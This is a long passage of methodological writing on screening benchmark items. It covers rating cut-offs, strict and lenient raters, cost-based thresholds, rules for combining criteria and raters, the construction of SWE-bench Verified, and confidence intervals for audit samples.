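| Score | Items with this score | Pass rate if this is the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 100% |
| 2 | 10 | 98% |
| 3 | 36 | 93% |
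| 4 | 90 | 75% |
| 5 | 60 | 30% |

The same ratings give a pass rate of 93% if the builder accepts items scoring 3 or higher, 75% if the cut-off is 4, and 30% if it is 5. Raising the cut-off by a point lowers the pass rate by the share of items that scored exactly the old cut-off. Going from 3 to 4 lowers it by 18 percentage points, because 36 items scored 3, and going from 4 to 5 lowers it by another 45. In the *IntelliAsk* pilot, by contrast, so many scores were 1 or 5 that moving the cut-off anywhere between 2 and 5 would have changed the pass rate by less than 15 points.

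Chen and colleagues screened their chemistry questions, each of which comes with a picture of a molecule or reaction. A language model scored 1,264 candidates from 1 to 5 on whether the distractors were plausible, whether the question was meaningful, whether only one answer was best, and whether solving it required the picture. The model scored each question three times, with the options in a different order each time, and a question passed if its average was at least 4.0. This removed 84 candidates, leaving 93.4%. A cut-off of 3.0 would have removed only one.

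The higher cut-off removed real defects when it rejected the other 83 questions. Eight chemists rated 60 of the rejected questions without knowing the model's decisions. These had a respectable overall average of 3.68, but the chemists gave them an average of only 2.70 for needing the picture, against 4.75 for accepted questions. A test-taker could answer many of the rejected questions from the options or from general chemistry, which defeats the purpose of a benchmark on interpreting chemical structures.

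### What a score of 3 means

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* labels a 3 "acceptable", a 4 "good" and a 5 "excellent". *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (An, 2026) rates multiple-choice maths questions on another five-point scale, where a 3 means noticeable issues that could affect learning or validity, a 4 means minor issues and a 5 means no issues. Both scales use a 2 for serious problems.

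With the first set of labels, a builder could fairly call 93% of the 200 invented items acceptable. With the second, the same 93% would include 36 items whose flaws might make the test less valid. An's summary of the results is stricter still. It counts only a 5 as high quality and groups 3s and 4s as needing review. By that standard, 30% of the invented items are high quality.

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* calls its own pass rule conservative, since all three ratings must reach the cut-off, but that cut-off is only "acceptable", not "good".

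Some scales don't label individual scores. In *AquiLLM* (2026), researchers rated the faithfulness of a model's answers from 1 to 5, relying on a shared understanding of faithfulness they had developed over about a year of using the system together. That may work within the group, but an outsider can't tell whether a 3 should pass. The raters also had to explain every score in writing, and a benchmark builder could use such comments to work out afterwards what each number meant.

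Instructions can shift the cut-off even when the labels stay the same. *TS-Skill* told its reviewers to use the most generous reasonable interpretation when judging whether a question was answerable and its answer correct. The yes-or-no form that AlQadi and colleagues used accepts some natural ambiguity if the question has a reasonable interpretation. The vague Lorvanex item might pass under that rule, because "how much better" can reasonably refer to the number of headaches. Readers therefore need both the instructions and the labels to interpret a pass rate.

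### Strict and lenient raters

Two raters can also read the same label and apply it differently. A simple model treats severity as a shift along an underlying scale of quality. Assume that the items' quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that a rater accepts every item above some point on it. If a typical rater accepts a share *P* of the items, a rater who is stricter by *s* standard deviations accepts:

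$$P' = \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(P) - s\right)$$

Here Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point, and Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts a share back into a point. A pass rate of 75% puts the typical rater's cut-off 0.67 standard deviations below the mean. A rater who is stricter by half a standard deviation draws the line at 0.17 below the mean and accepts about 57%. The same shift has different effects at other cut-offs:

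| Cut-off | Lenient by half a standard deviation | Typical rater | Strict by half a standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98% | 93% | 84% |
| 4 | 88% | 75% | 57% |
| 5 | 49% | 30% | 15% |

Half a standard deviation is a realistic difference. An had two language models, one from Google and one from OpenAI, rate three sets of about 1,000 maths questions on 24 criteria. One set came from the SAT, a US college entrance exam, and the two models had written the others. Google's model gave a 5 in 88% to 93% of its ratings, depending on the set, and OpenAI's in 74% to 76%. In the severity model, these gaps correspond to shifts of about 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations. The average scores differed by only about 0.2 points, so a builder comparing averages could easily have missed the difference.

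However, OpenAI's model was not stricter than Google's by the same amount across the whole scale. Google's model gave the SAT questions a 3 or higher in 98% of its ratings. A uniform difference in strictness would have put the figure for OpenAI's model at about 94%, but it was 98.6%. The two models disagreed about what deserves a 5 but largely agreed on how often a problem was serious, so a cut-off of 3 would have nearly hidden the difference between them.

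Severity also varied by criterion. OpenAI's model was much stricter about how much thinking the SAT questions required, with an average of 3.64 against 4.73. Google's was stricter about unsupported content (4.18 against 5.00), probably because some questions referred to graphs lost during text extraction. Correcting for severity with one number per rater would therefore overcorrect some criteria and undercorrect others. An recommends reporting the rater model, its prompt and the scoring procedure with any conclusion about quality, and checking whether the conclusion holds with a different rater.

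### A cut-off based on costs

Even with clear labels and consistent raters, the builder still has to decide which label is good enough. One way is to compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *a* be the cost of keeping a flawed item, *b* the cost of losing a sound one, and *p* the probability that an item with a given score is flawed. Keeping the item has an expected cost of *ap*, and dropping it has an expected cost of *b*(1 − *p*). The builder should keep it when the first is smaller:

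$$ap < b(1-p) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p < \frac{b}{a+b}$$

If a flawed item costs four times as much as a lost sound one, *a* is 4*b* and the limit is *b*/5*b*, or 20%.

To turn this limit into a cut-off, the builder needs to know how often items with each score are flawed. Suppose experts work through all 200 invented items and find 36 flawed ones. The last column gives the total cost of each cut-off, counting 4 for every flawed item kept and 1 for every sound item lost:

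| Score | Items | Flawed | Share flawed | Total cost if this is the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 100% | 144 |
| 2 | 10 | 8 | 80% | 128 |
| 3 | 36 | 12 | 33% | 98 |
| 4 | 90 | 9 | 10% | 74 |
| 5 | 60 | 3 | 5% | 119 |

The best cut-off is 4, because items that scored 4 are below the 20% limit and items that scored 3 are above it. With this cut-off, the builder would keep 12 flawed items and lose 26 sound ones.

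The 20% limit should not be applied to the accepted set as a whole. With a cut-off of 3, 24 of the 186 accepted items (13%) are flawed. One in three of the items that scored 3 is flawed, and the overall rate is below 20% only because the accepted set also includes good items with higher scores.

The builder needs only a rough estimate of how bad each kind of error is. In this example, 4 is the best cut-off whenever accepting a flawed item is between two and nine times as bad as rejecting a sound one. Below that range, 3 is better, and just above it, 5 is better.

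The ratio depends on the project. A flawed item can distort the score of every model tested, while a lost item only has to be replaced, which is usually cheap at the 28 cents an item that Islam and colleagues paid for generation. But some items are hard to replace. Only 51 of Chen and colleagues' 1,180 questions ask why a structure needs particular reaction conditions, because papers rarely explain this, so losing one of them does more damage than losing one of the many questions about mechanisms.

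The builder can also pay an expert to review doubtful items. Suppose a review always reveals whether an item is flawed and costs half as much as losing a sound item. Reviewing the 36 items that scored 3 would then cost as much as losing 18 sound items, whereas rejecting them all would lose 24.

### When more than one score is reasonable

The cost rule assumes that every item is either flawed or sound, but when an ambiguity is borderline, careful raters may find both verdicts reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem, called rating indeterminacy, in ratings of model outputs for properties such as toxicity. It classifies an output as toxic if at least a certain share of raters would call it toxic, and describes the choice of that share as "a policy determination".

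They also distinguish forced choice, where raters pick one answer, from response sets, where raters mark every answer they consider reasonable. Suppose ten raters judge whether a question is clear. Four think only "yes" is reasonable, two think only "no" is, and four could defend either. Under forced choice, anywhere from four to eight raters could say "yes". If at least half must say "yes" for the question to pass, the result could depend on which answer the undecided raters pick. With response sets, eight raters would mark "yes" and six would mark "no", which would show that some raters found both answers reasonable.

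In simulations, Guerdan and colleagues found that decisions based on a single rating per item differed from decisions based on the whole population of raters for 30% of items. The simulated raters were often deeply divided, so the figure would probably be lower for a benchmark in which most questions are plainly clear. The 30% figure is more relevant to items near the cut-off.

When unsure, people may also lean towards one rating and models towards another. A model could then match people's forced choices well and still accept the wrong items. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, the final version of the paper, covers 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial models. LLM judges selected by their agreement with forced choices performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets.

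A benchmark builder could let raters mark two neighbouring scores. If a rater marks both 3 and 4 and the cut-off is 4, the item needs another review.

### Defending the choice

A builder who has the 200 ratings and wants to report more than 90% can simply choose a cut-off of 3. Fixing the cut-off before anyone rates an item removes the temptation to choose it for the result. This is easiest while writing the labels, when the builder can ask whether an item that fits each label belongs in the published test.

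The builder can report the neighbouring cut-offs in one more line, such as "75% at a cut-off of 4, 93% at 3 and 30% at 5". A yes-or-no form doesn't allow this because it has no neighbouring cut-offs. The builder can also rebuild the benchmark at each cut-off and compare how the tested models rank. If the ranking doesn't change, the choice of cut-off matters less to people who use the benchmark to compare models.

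Neither step shows that a 4 is good enough. To check that, the builder can mix items with known flaws into the set being rated and see what scores they get. Existing benchmarks are one source of such items. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for unusual patterns in models' answers and passes the suspicious questions to experts. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) also uses models' answers. It flags 6 of 165 questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult expert-written questions, as likely to have a wrong answer key, but only 5 of 1,317 in a set of school maths problems.

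Because such items are rare, a builder may have to plant errors, for example by changing the answer key or adding a second correct option. Planted errors are often cruder than natural ones, so raters may catch more of them, which makes the scores look more reliable than they are.

A set of test items with many planted flaws also exaggerates how often a given score means trouble. Let π be the share of flawed items in the real set. Bayes' rule then gives the odds that an item with a particular score is flawed:

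$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{P(\text{score} \mid \text{flawed})}{P(\text{score} \mid \text{sound})}$$

In the invented example, 25% of the flawed items and 49% of the sound ones scored 4. If half the items in the calibration set were flawed, about 34% of those that scored 4 would be flawed, and the builder would wrongly conclude that items scoring 4 exceed the 20% limit. In the real set, where 18% of all items are flawed, about 10% of those that scored 4 are flawed. The builder therefore needs a separate estimate of π, the share of flawed items in the real set, for example by having experts closely check a random sample.

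### Losing hard items along with bad ones

Raters sometimes give an item a low score because they find it hard, not because it is flawed. Models can also miss a valid question because it is hard. *ARCH-B* (2026) tested four models on 2,200 candidate questions and found 147 that all four missed. Such questions might be difficult, ambiguous or invalid, so people reviewed them instead of having them discarded automatically.

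*Teaching AI Through Benchmark Construction* (2026) describes a stricter procedure for questions that require searching the web. Reviewers remove a question if they still disagree about it after revision, or if no model makes a meaningful attempt to search for the answer. The paper justifies removing disputed questions as putting quality before quantity. Both rules catch poorly defined questions, but a sound question that is too hard for every current model could also be removed, even though it might be one of the most useful in the benchmark.

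On 36 of the 600 questions, at most four of Chen and colleagues' eight chemists chose the key, and it is hard to tell which of these questions have wrong keys and which are just difficult. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 missed 15 of the 36 (42%), compared with 22% of the other 564. Its 58% accuracy on the 36 is still far above the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that many of the keys are right. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a related OpenAI model wrote the questions and the two models may share some mistakes. Dropping all 36 would raise GPT-5.4's score only from 76.7% to 77.8%.

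A question can also seem difficult because it is defective. Zheng and colleagues compared six models as question writers and found that those that produced more defective questions also tended to write questions that separated strong models from weak ones less well, with a correlation of −0.62. Six models are too few to establish a general pattern, but comparing how strong and weak models perform is useful for checking single questions. If strong models answer a question correctly and weak ones miss it, the question is probably hard but sound. If strong models miss it as often as weak ones do, an expert should check the answer key and the wording. An expert should always check a question that every model misses, because there is no difference between strong and weak models to judge it by.

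How many hard questions a strict cut-off removes depends on the criterion. Most of the questions that Chen and colleagues rejected scored lowest on whether they needed the picture, so the cut-off mainly removed questions with a shortcut. A strict cut-off for clarity is more likely to remove good hard questions. On the four-point clarity scale suggested earlier, a 3 means that a question has one reading but the rater had to reread it. A hard question may well need rereading, so requiring a 4 would remove some good questions, while requiring at least a 3 would remove only those that raters found ambiguous or could not understand.

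The cut-off rule can allow for this by giving hard items a higher value. If losing a sound ordinary item counts as 1, losing a sound hard item as 3, and accepting a flawed item still as 4, the limit on the share of flawed items rises from 20% to 3/7, or about 43%. Hard items that scored 3 in the invented set would then stay in, provided they are flawed about as often as the other items with that score. If raters miss more flaws in hard items, the true share could be above 43%, so the builder should have experts check some of them before relaxing the cut-off.

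## Combining criteria and raters into one decision

A cut-off applies to one score, but three raters scoring an item on three criteria produce nine scores, which the builder must combine into one decision to accept or reject. The rules for combining them can change the pass rate as much as moving the cut-off does.

### Several criteria, one verdict

The builder can accept an item if its average score reaches the cut-off, or only if every score does. The second rule is the same as requiring the lowest score to reach the cut-off.

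An average lets good scores make up for a bad one. Suppose a rater gives the atomic-number question 5 for clarity, 5 for relevance and 5 for faithfulness, but 1 on whether it has only one correct answer. The average is 4, so the question passes at a cut-off of 4, even though a model can choose a correct option and be marked wrong. If every score has to reach 4, the question fails.

Adding criteria makes this worse. With three criteria, scores of 5, 5 and 1 average 3.67 and fail. With the 24 criteria that An used for maths questions, an item could score 1 on six and 5 on the other 18 and still average 4.0. If the builder averages the scores, any single flaw has less effect on the result of a longer form, even though the form looks like a more careful check.

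Averaging ratings makes sense for qualities that can compensate for each other, such as style and plausible distractors. No other quality can compensate for a wrong answer key, so a builder can require the ratings for the key's correctness and the answer's uniqueness to each reach the cut-off, and average the rest.

When an item must pass every criterion, small failure rates add up. If 90% of items pass each of three criteria and the failures are independent, only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%, pass all three. With five criteria the figure is 59%, and with ten it is 35%. Some of those failures are raters' mistakes, and one mistaken fail is enough to reject a sound item.

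However, failures are rarely independent. If three criteria each pass 90% of items, the joint pass rate could range from 70%, if no item fails twice, to 90%, if the same items fail all three. In *MobileDev-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which models fix problems in mobile apps, reviewers checked 541 tasks and failed 84 for their descriptions and 99 for their tests. If these failures were independent, about 15 tasks would have failed on both, but 55 did. After review, 407 tasks (75%) remained, whereas independent failures would have left about 373 (69%). The overlap makes sense, because a test is more likely to require something unexpected when the description is vague.

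*OKBench*'s pass rate fell from 92% to 66% when questions had to be fresh as well as clear. Both rates come from 240 judgments by four raters, who called a question ambiguous 19 times, called one not fresh 58 times, and failed one for other reasons five times. The raters seem to have given each question one verdict, so a question that was both ambiguous and not fresh would have been counted under only one of those problems. The 92% for clarity may therefore be slightly too high.

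The paper gives the 92% in its main text and the 66% in an appendix, and treats clarity as the main measure because freshness is hard to judge. Freshness does seem hard to judge, since individual raters passed between 31 and 51 of their 60 questions, although they were mostly rating different ones. But a benchmark of new knowledge needs fresh questions, so leaving freshness out raises the pass rate by measuring a less useful property. On another day's set, GPT-4o chose the right option for 60% of the questions without seeing any news, against 25% expected from guessing. Weak distractors may explain part of that gap, but older knowledge probably explains some of it.

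### Several raters, one verdict

With several raters, the builder can reject an item if anyone objects, if a majority objects, or only if everyone does. A "unanimous" rule can mean the strictest of these, accepting an item only when all raters accept it, or the most lenient, rejecting it only when all raters reject it. Papers that use the term therefore need to specify which verdict must be unanimous.

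Suppose three raters work independently, and each has a 0.6 chance of flagging a flawed item and a 0.1 chance of wrongly flagging a sound one. If one flag is enough to reject an item, a flawed item gets through only when all three raters miss it, which has a probability of 0.4³, or 6.4%. A sound item survives with a probability of 0.9³, or 72.9%, so the builder loses 27.1% of the sound items.

A majority rejects an item when two or three raters flag it:

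$$3(0.6)^2(0.4) + (0.6)^3 = 0.648 \qquad\qquad 3(0.1)^2(0.9) + (0.1)^3 = 0.028$$

It therefore rejects 64.8% of the flawed items and 2.8% of the sound ones. The last two columns of the table show the results of applying each rule to 1,000 items, 100 of them flawed.

| Who must object | Flawed items caught | Sound items rejected | Pass rate | Flawed share of accepted items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only rater | 60% | 10% | 85% | 4.7% |
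| Any of three | 93.6% | 27.1% | 66% | 1.0% |
| Two of three | 64.8% | 2.8% | 91% | 3.9% |
| All three | 21.6% | 0.1% | 98% | 8.0% |

The last three rows use the same raters and items, but the row with the highest pass rate has the worst set of accepted items.

A majority vote catches hardly more flawed items than a single rater, but it wrongly rejects fewer sound ones. It can catch fewer flaws than a single rater when the defects are subtle and most raters miss them, such as a second correct option. If each rater catches only 40% of flaws, a majority of three catches 35%.

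The best rule also depends on how many items are flawed to begin with. In this example, switching from a majority vote to rejecting an item if any rater objects removes 29 more flawed items and 219 more sound ones. The switch is worthwhile only if keeping a flawed item is at least 7.6 times as bad as losing a sound one. If half of the 1,000 items were flawed, the switch would remove 144 more flawed items and 122 more sound ones, so it would be worthwhile even if the two mistakes were equally bad.

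A builder can also send items with exactly one objection to an expert. In the original example, the expert would review 248 items, 29 of them flawed. If the expert judges them all correctly, the final set has 875 sound items and 6 flawed ones.

These figures assume that raters miss different flaws. Suppose instead that 60% of flaws are obvious to everyone and 40% are visible only to a specialist. Each non-specialist still catches 60%, but three together catch the same 60%, whichever rule the builder uses to combine their ratings.

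Averaging the raters' scores takes into account how bad each rater thought the item was. Scores of 4, 4 and 1 pass by majority at a cut-off of 4, but fail on average because their mean is 3. With three raters on a five-point scale, averaging is never more lenient than a majority at this cut-off, because two scores of 3 or less can't average 4 with any third score. On other scales it can be more lenient. If raters score severity from 0 to 3 and the builder rejects at 2, an item scored 2, 2 and 1 is rejected by majority but accepted on its average of 1.67.

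The choice of rule can matter a great deal even with two raters. Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *VIAS*, had a model write workplace dilemmas, each meant to turn on one value, such as transparency. Two annotators independently answered whether the assigned value was relevant to the central decision in 20 of them. One said yes to 17 and the other to 16:

| Rule for accepting | Scenarios accepted | Pass rate |
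|---|---|---|
| Both annotators say yes | 14 | 70% |
| At least one says yes | 19 | 95% |

A third figure is the share of individual judgments that were favourable, 33 out of 40, or 82.5%. With two raters, the acceptance rates under the strict and lenient rules always differ by the share of items on which the raters disagree, here 25%. Mittal and colleagues report each annotator's count and both combined counts, and warn that relevance is less clear for some scenarios than the high rates of "yes" suggest.

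### Which step comes first

When there are several raters and several criteria, the order in which the builder combines them can reverse the verdict. Suppose each of three raters fails an item on a different criterion:

| | Clarity | Relevance | Faithfulness | Rater's own verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rater | Fail | Pass | Pass | Reject |
| Second rater | Pass | Fail | Pass | Reject |
| Third rater | Pass | Pass | Fail | Reject |
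| Majority | Pass | Pass | Pass | Reject |

Suppose three raters judge an item on clarity, relevance and faithfulness, and each fails it on a different criterion. If an item must pass every criterion, all three raters reject it. But if the builder first takes a majority vote on each criterion, all three criteria pass by two to one, and the builder accepts the item.

Neither order is always right. The three objections may be unrelated slips, in which case the item is fine, or they may be reactions to the same vague phrase, since one defect can lower several scores. Someone has to read the raters' comments to find out which.

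If the builder rejects an item whenever any rater fails it on any criterion, the result is the same whether the builder combines ratings across criteria or across raters first. OpenAI used this strict rule to build a well-known coding benchmark.

### The construction of SWE-bench Verified

People wrote the tasks in SWE-bench, which come from users' problem reports in 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives one of these reports and the project's code and has to write a fix. Hidden tests then check whether the fix works.

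The projects' developers wrote these tests to check their own fixes, so the tests can reject other correct fixes. One report is about a function that ignores a setting called `copy`. The tests require the function to show a warning that the setting is being phased out, in the exact wording the developers agreed on later. A model that sees only the report has almost no chance of producing that wording.

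OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the company and SWE-bench's creators looked for such tasks. OpenAI's engineers first labelled 50 tasks carefully and used them as an entry test for raters. The 93 software developers who took part then rated 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, with three of them judging each task separately. OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* set out the severity scale, paraphrased here:

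| Label | Problem description | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It is clear what a solution must do. | They accept every correct solution. |
| 1 | There are gaps, but one sensible reading. | They accept most correct solutions but may reject unusual ones. |
| 2 | It is vague, and success could mean several things. | They may reject perfectly reasonable solutions. |
| 3 | It is almost impossible to understand without more information. | They are too narrow or broad, or check something else. |

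Raters had to justify each label in at least 100 characters. They could also flag any other major problem, and they estimated how long an experienced developer would need for the fix.

Labels of 2 and 3 counted as severe. OpenAI chose four categories instead of just severe and not severe to record finer detail. It selected tasks using only the cut at 2, but it published all the labels, so anyone can apply a stricter cut and keep only tasks with labels of 0.

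For each criterion, OpenAI used the most severe of the three labels, reasoning that raters easily overlook problems and the problems can be ambiguous. It removed a task if this label was 2 or 3 for either the description or the tests, or if there was another major problem. At least one rater found the description too vague in 38.3% of the tasks and the tests unfair in 61.1%. Altogether, OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks.

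These figures imply that at least 31.1% of all tasks failed both criteria, since 38.3% and 61.1% add up to 31.1 points more than the 68.3% removed in total. So at least four fifths of the tasks with a vague description also had unfair tests. Rating the descriptions and looking for other problems removed only 7.2% of all tasks beyond those removed by the test ratings.

Under this rule, a sound task must pass six judgments, by three raters on two criteria. If each judgment had an independent 10% chance of wrongly failing it, 47% of sound tasks would be rejected. OpenAI admits that the process rejects too many tasks and is "likely to be overzealous", but accepts this in return for more confidence in the tasks that remain.

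About 540 tasks remained. For the final 500, the company included as many tasks as possible that would take a developer more than an hour, then chose the rest at random.

GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original SWE-bench to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. The new set's larger share of quick fixes explains part of the rise. But GPT-4o and the programs that ran it also did better when OpenAI compared tasks with similar time estimates, most clearly on tasks estimated to take under an hour. Removing impossible tasks should have this effect, but removing sound yet confusing tasks could too, because a time estimate does not capture everything that makes a task hard for a model.

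The two scores also allow a rough estimate of how many sound tasks were removed. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the 31.7% of tasks that were kept, or 10.5% of all tasks. The other 5.5 percentage points of its original 16% must have come from removed tasks, so it solved about 8% of those. If the sound tasks among them were as easy as the tasks that were kept, about a quarter of the removed tasks were sound.

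This estimate assumes the final 500 are typical of all the survivors. It could also be too high, because a model can pass an unfair test if it saw the original fix during training. Still, 8% is far below 33.2%, which suggests the filter mostly removed tasks that really were worse.

### The same ratings under other rules

Because the raw labels are public, other researchers can combine them differently. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) uses only tasks on which all three raters gave the same verdict, to compare an automatic rater with undisputed labels. All three raters rejected the description of 61 tasks and the tests of 321.

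In *SPICE*, Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2025) took the majority verdict instead, but only for 110 tasks, which they also used to evaluate an automatic rater. They calculated a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 for the tests and reported two different values for the descriptions, 0.21 and 0.24. Agreement was about as low when their own team rated 840 similar tasks over seven weeks, even though the team met weekly to discuss disagreements.

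These figures are enough to estimate what a majority rule would have done to all 1,699 tasks, assuming that the alphas describe accept-or-reject verdicts on the whole set. For the tests, the calculation goes as follows:

1. At least one rater rejected the tests of about 1,038 tasks, and all three rejected 321, so the raters were split on about 717.
2. Two of the three pairs of raters disagree on every split task. Averaged over all tasks, 28% of pairs disagreed.
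3. An alpha of 0.41 means that this is 59% of the disagreement expected by chance, which must therefore be about 48%. That requires roughly 39% of all 5,097 verdicts, or 2,000, to be rejections.
4. The 321 unanimous rejections account for 963 of these. The remaining 1,040 or so fall on the 717 split tasks, so about 320 of those tasks had two rejections and the others had one.

A majority vote would therefore have rejected the tests of about 640 tasks, or 38%. The ranges in the table allow for rounding in the alphas.

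| Who must object | Descriptions rejected | Tests rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Any of three | 38.3% | 61.1% |
| Two of three (estimate) | 11% to 15% | 35% to 41% |
| All three | 3.6% | 18.9% |

The share of descriptions counted as vague changes more than tenfold even though the ratings stay the same. A majority rule would probably have removed between 35% and 56% of the tasks for these two reasons, depending on how many tasks had both problems. The strong overlap in the actual results suggests a figure in the lower half of that range. Neither team built this larger benchmark and tested models on it, so it is unclear how much lower GPT-4o's score would have been.

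To find out which rule is more accurate, researchers need tasks whose status they already know. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, collected 112 tasks with unfair tests and 94 with fair ones, using earlier human reviews and the results of coding models. Two language models judged each task, and the researchers flagged it only if both objected:

| Judge | Unfair tests caught, out of 112 | Fair tests wrongly flagged, out of 94 |
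|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol | 105 | 17 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 100 | 4 |
| Both must object | 100 | 4 |

Aggarwal and Hu conclude that requiring agreement removes most false flags with little loss. That is true compared with GPT alone, but Claude alone did exactly as well as the pair. GPT flagged every task that Claude flagged, plus some others, so adding GPT's vote never changed Claude's result. If their errors had been independent, the pair would have caught about 94 unfair tests and wrongly flagged about one fair one. A builder who combines raters should therefore compare the combination with each rater alone. Most of the known unfair tests were clear cases that three people had rejected unanimously, so the experiment provides little evidence about split tasks, where the choice of rule matters most.

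Rejecting a task when any of three people objects still does not catch everything. The same pair of models flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which was filtered this way. The rule is easiest to justify when candidates are plentiful. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) started with about 580,000 candidate tasks for training coding models. One of its filters kept a task only if three different language models all found its description adequate. It still ended up with 32,079 tasks, so losing some sound ones did little harm.

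Raters can also discuss their disagreements instead of voting. For *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), pairs of annotators reviewed each other's labels and agreed on a final one, and 1,632 of 2,456 tasks passed. Discussion can clear up a misreading that a vote would count as a real objection, but it can also let a confident rater talk a colleague out of a valid objection. The builder should therefore keep the labels from before the discussion.

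## What a rated sample says about the whole benchmark

If raters reject 10 of the 200 items in an audit, the builder can estimate that they would reject 5% of the whole benchmark. A different 200 items would probably have given a different figure, so the builder also needs to know how far off 5% could be.

### From 10 rejects in 200 to a range

The usual calculation requires a random sample, in which every item has the same chance of selection. Suppose raters would reject a share *p* of the benchmark's items, and the benchmark is much larger than the sample. The chance of exactly *k* rejects among *n* sampled items then follows the binomial distribution:

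$$P(k) = \frac{n!}{k!\,(n-k)!}\; p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

The builder knows *k* and *n* but not *p*, and can work out which values of *p* would make the result surprising. If *p* were 2.4%, only 2.5% of samples would have 10 or more rejects. If *p* were 9.0%, only 2.5% of samples would have 10 or fewer. The range from 2.4% to 9.0% is the exact 95% confidence interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval. Intervals calculated this way include the true value at least 95% of the time.

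The same reasoning applies when raters reject nothing. If the whole benchmark's reject rate is *p*, the chance of no rejects in 100 items is (1 − *p*)<sup>100</sup>, which falls to 5% when *p* is 2.95%. So a sample of 100 with no rejects does not rule out a reject rate of almost 3%. Dividing 3 by the number of items gives nearly the same limit. The 2.95% limit is one-sided, and the upper end of the two-sided 95% interval is 3.6%.

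These ranges are wide enough to change how one interprets an audit. The 3 wrong keys in Islam and colleagues' sample of 100 machine learning items suggest about 26 more among the other 870, but the number could be anywhere from a handful to almost 80. None of their 22 personal finance items had a wrong key, which is compatible with an error rate of up to 13%.

Many textbooks teach a simpler interval, which adds and subtracts a margin based on the normal distribution:

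$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

For 10 rejects in a sample of 200, the normal approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.0% to 8.0% for the benchmark's reject rate, which is not far off. For no rejects in 100, it gives 0% to 0%, as if the builder had rated every item. Samples with no rejects are common when a benchmark is good. If raters would reject 2% of all items, 13% of samples of 100 would contain no rejects, and the interval from each of those samples would exclude the true rate.

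Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, show that the formula is unreliable far more often than textbooks indicate. They recommend the Wilson interval as one of two alternatives for small samples. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives formulas for both the Wilson and exact intervals in *Confidence intervals*, part of its statistics handbook. The Wilson interval for 10 in 200 is 2.7% to 9.0%.

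Statisticians often criticize exact intervals for being too wide, as *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) explains, but the coverage of these intervals never falls below the stated level. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues prefer them in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (2024) because they would rather have people check slightly too many items than too few. Either kind of interval would improve on the usual practice, since Klie and colleagues found only a few papers that reported an error rate at all, and those gave no interval.

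*OmniCoT* (2026), a benchmark of questions about panoramic images, is an exception. Four annotators checked each of 348 questions chosen at random from its 20,560, and the paper reports a 95% interval of 95.37% to 98.88% for the accuracy of the answers. This interval uses the normal approximation and implies that 10 of the 348 answers were wrong. The exact interval is only slightly different, at 94.8% to 98.6%, but its lower end is below 95%.

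### Small benchmarks

The precision of a random sample depends mainly on its size, not on the share of the benchmark it covers. The 348 questions would have given almost the same interval if *OmniCoT* had contained two million questions.

The exception is a sample that covers a large part of a small benchmark, since few items are left unrated. Suppose the 200 rated items come from a set of 400. The exact calculation then uses the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement, and gives a range of 13 to 31 rejects in the whole set, or 3.3% to 7.8%. The binomial range was 2.4% to 9.0%. Klie and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that the binomial is good enough if the sample is less than a tenth of the set.

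With the textbook formula, the builder can make the correction by multiplying the margin by a factor that shrinks to 0 when the sample includes every item:

$$\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{N-1}}$$

Here *N* is the size of the whole set. *ES-Trace* (Xu, Wang and Tan, 2026) used this correction to plan a check of a language model's scores for how well documents disclose ethical sourcing. For a sample of 230 of the 1,447 scores, the correction reduces the largest possible margin of error from 6.5 to 5.9 percentage points.

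### Sampling some groups more heavily

A builder may want more ratings from some groups than from others, perhaps because one group is small or likely to contain defects. In a stratified sample, the builder divides the benchmark into groups and draws items randomly from each. If the builder samples a larger share of some groups than of others, the results have to be weighted by each group's size in the benchmark.

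An audit by Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, shows how much the weights can matter. They studied a benchmark of 508 questions that models answer by writing database queries. The answer key is a reference query, and a language model had already flagged some of these as suspect. Two experts then judged all the flagged questions and random samples of the others:

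| Group | Questions | Judged | Found defective | Rate | Estimated defects in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 73 | 73 | 40 | 54.8% | 40 |
| Examined but not flagged | 130 | 40 | 8 | 20.0% | 26 |
| All others | 305 | 40 | 3 | 7.5% | 23 |

The experts found 51 defects in 153 questions, or 33%. This figure is far too high for the whole benchmark, because nearly half the judged questions came from the suspect group, which makes up only 14% of the benchmark. Scaling each group's defect count up to the group's full size gives about 89 defects in 508 questions, or 17.5%.

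Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the largest group, where 40 rated questions represent 305. The exact interval for that group's rate is 1.6% to 20.4%, or about 5 to 62 questions. Even if the other two groups' estimates were exactly right, the overall rate could still range from 14% to 25%.

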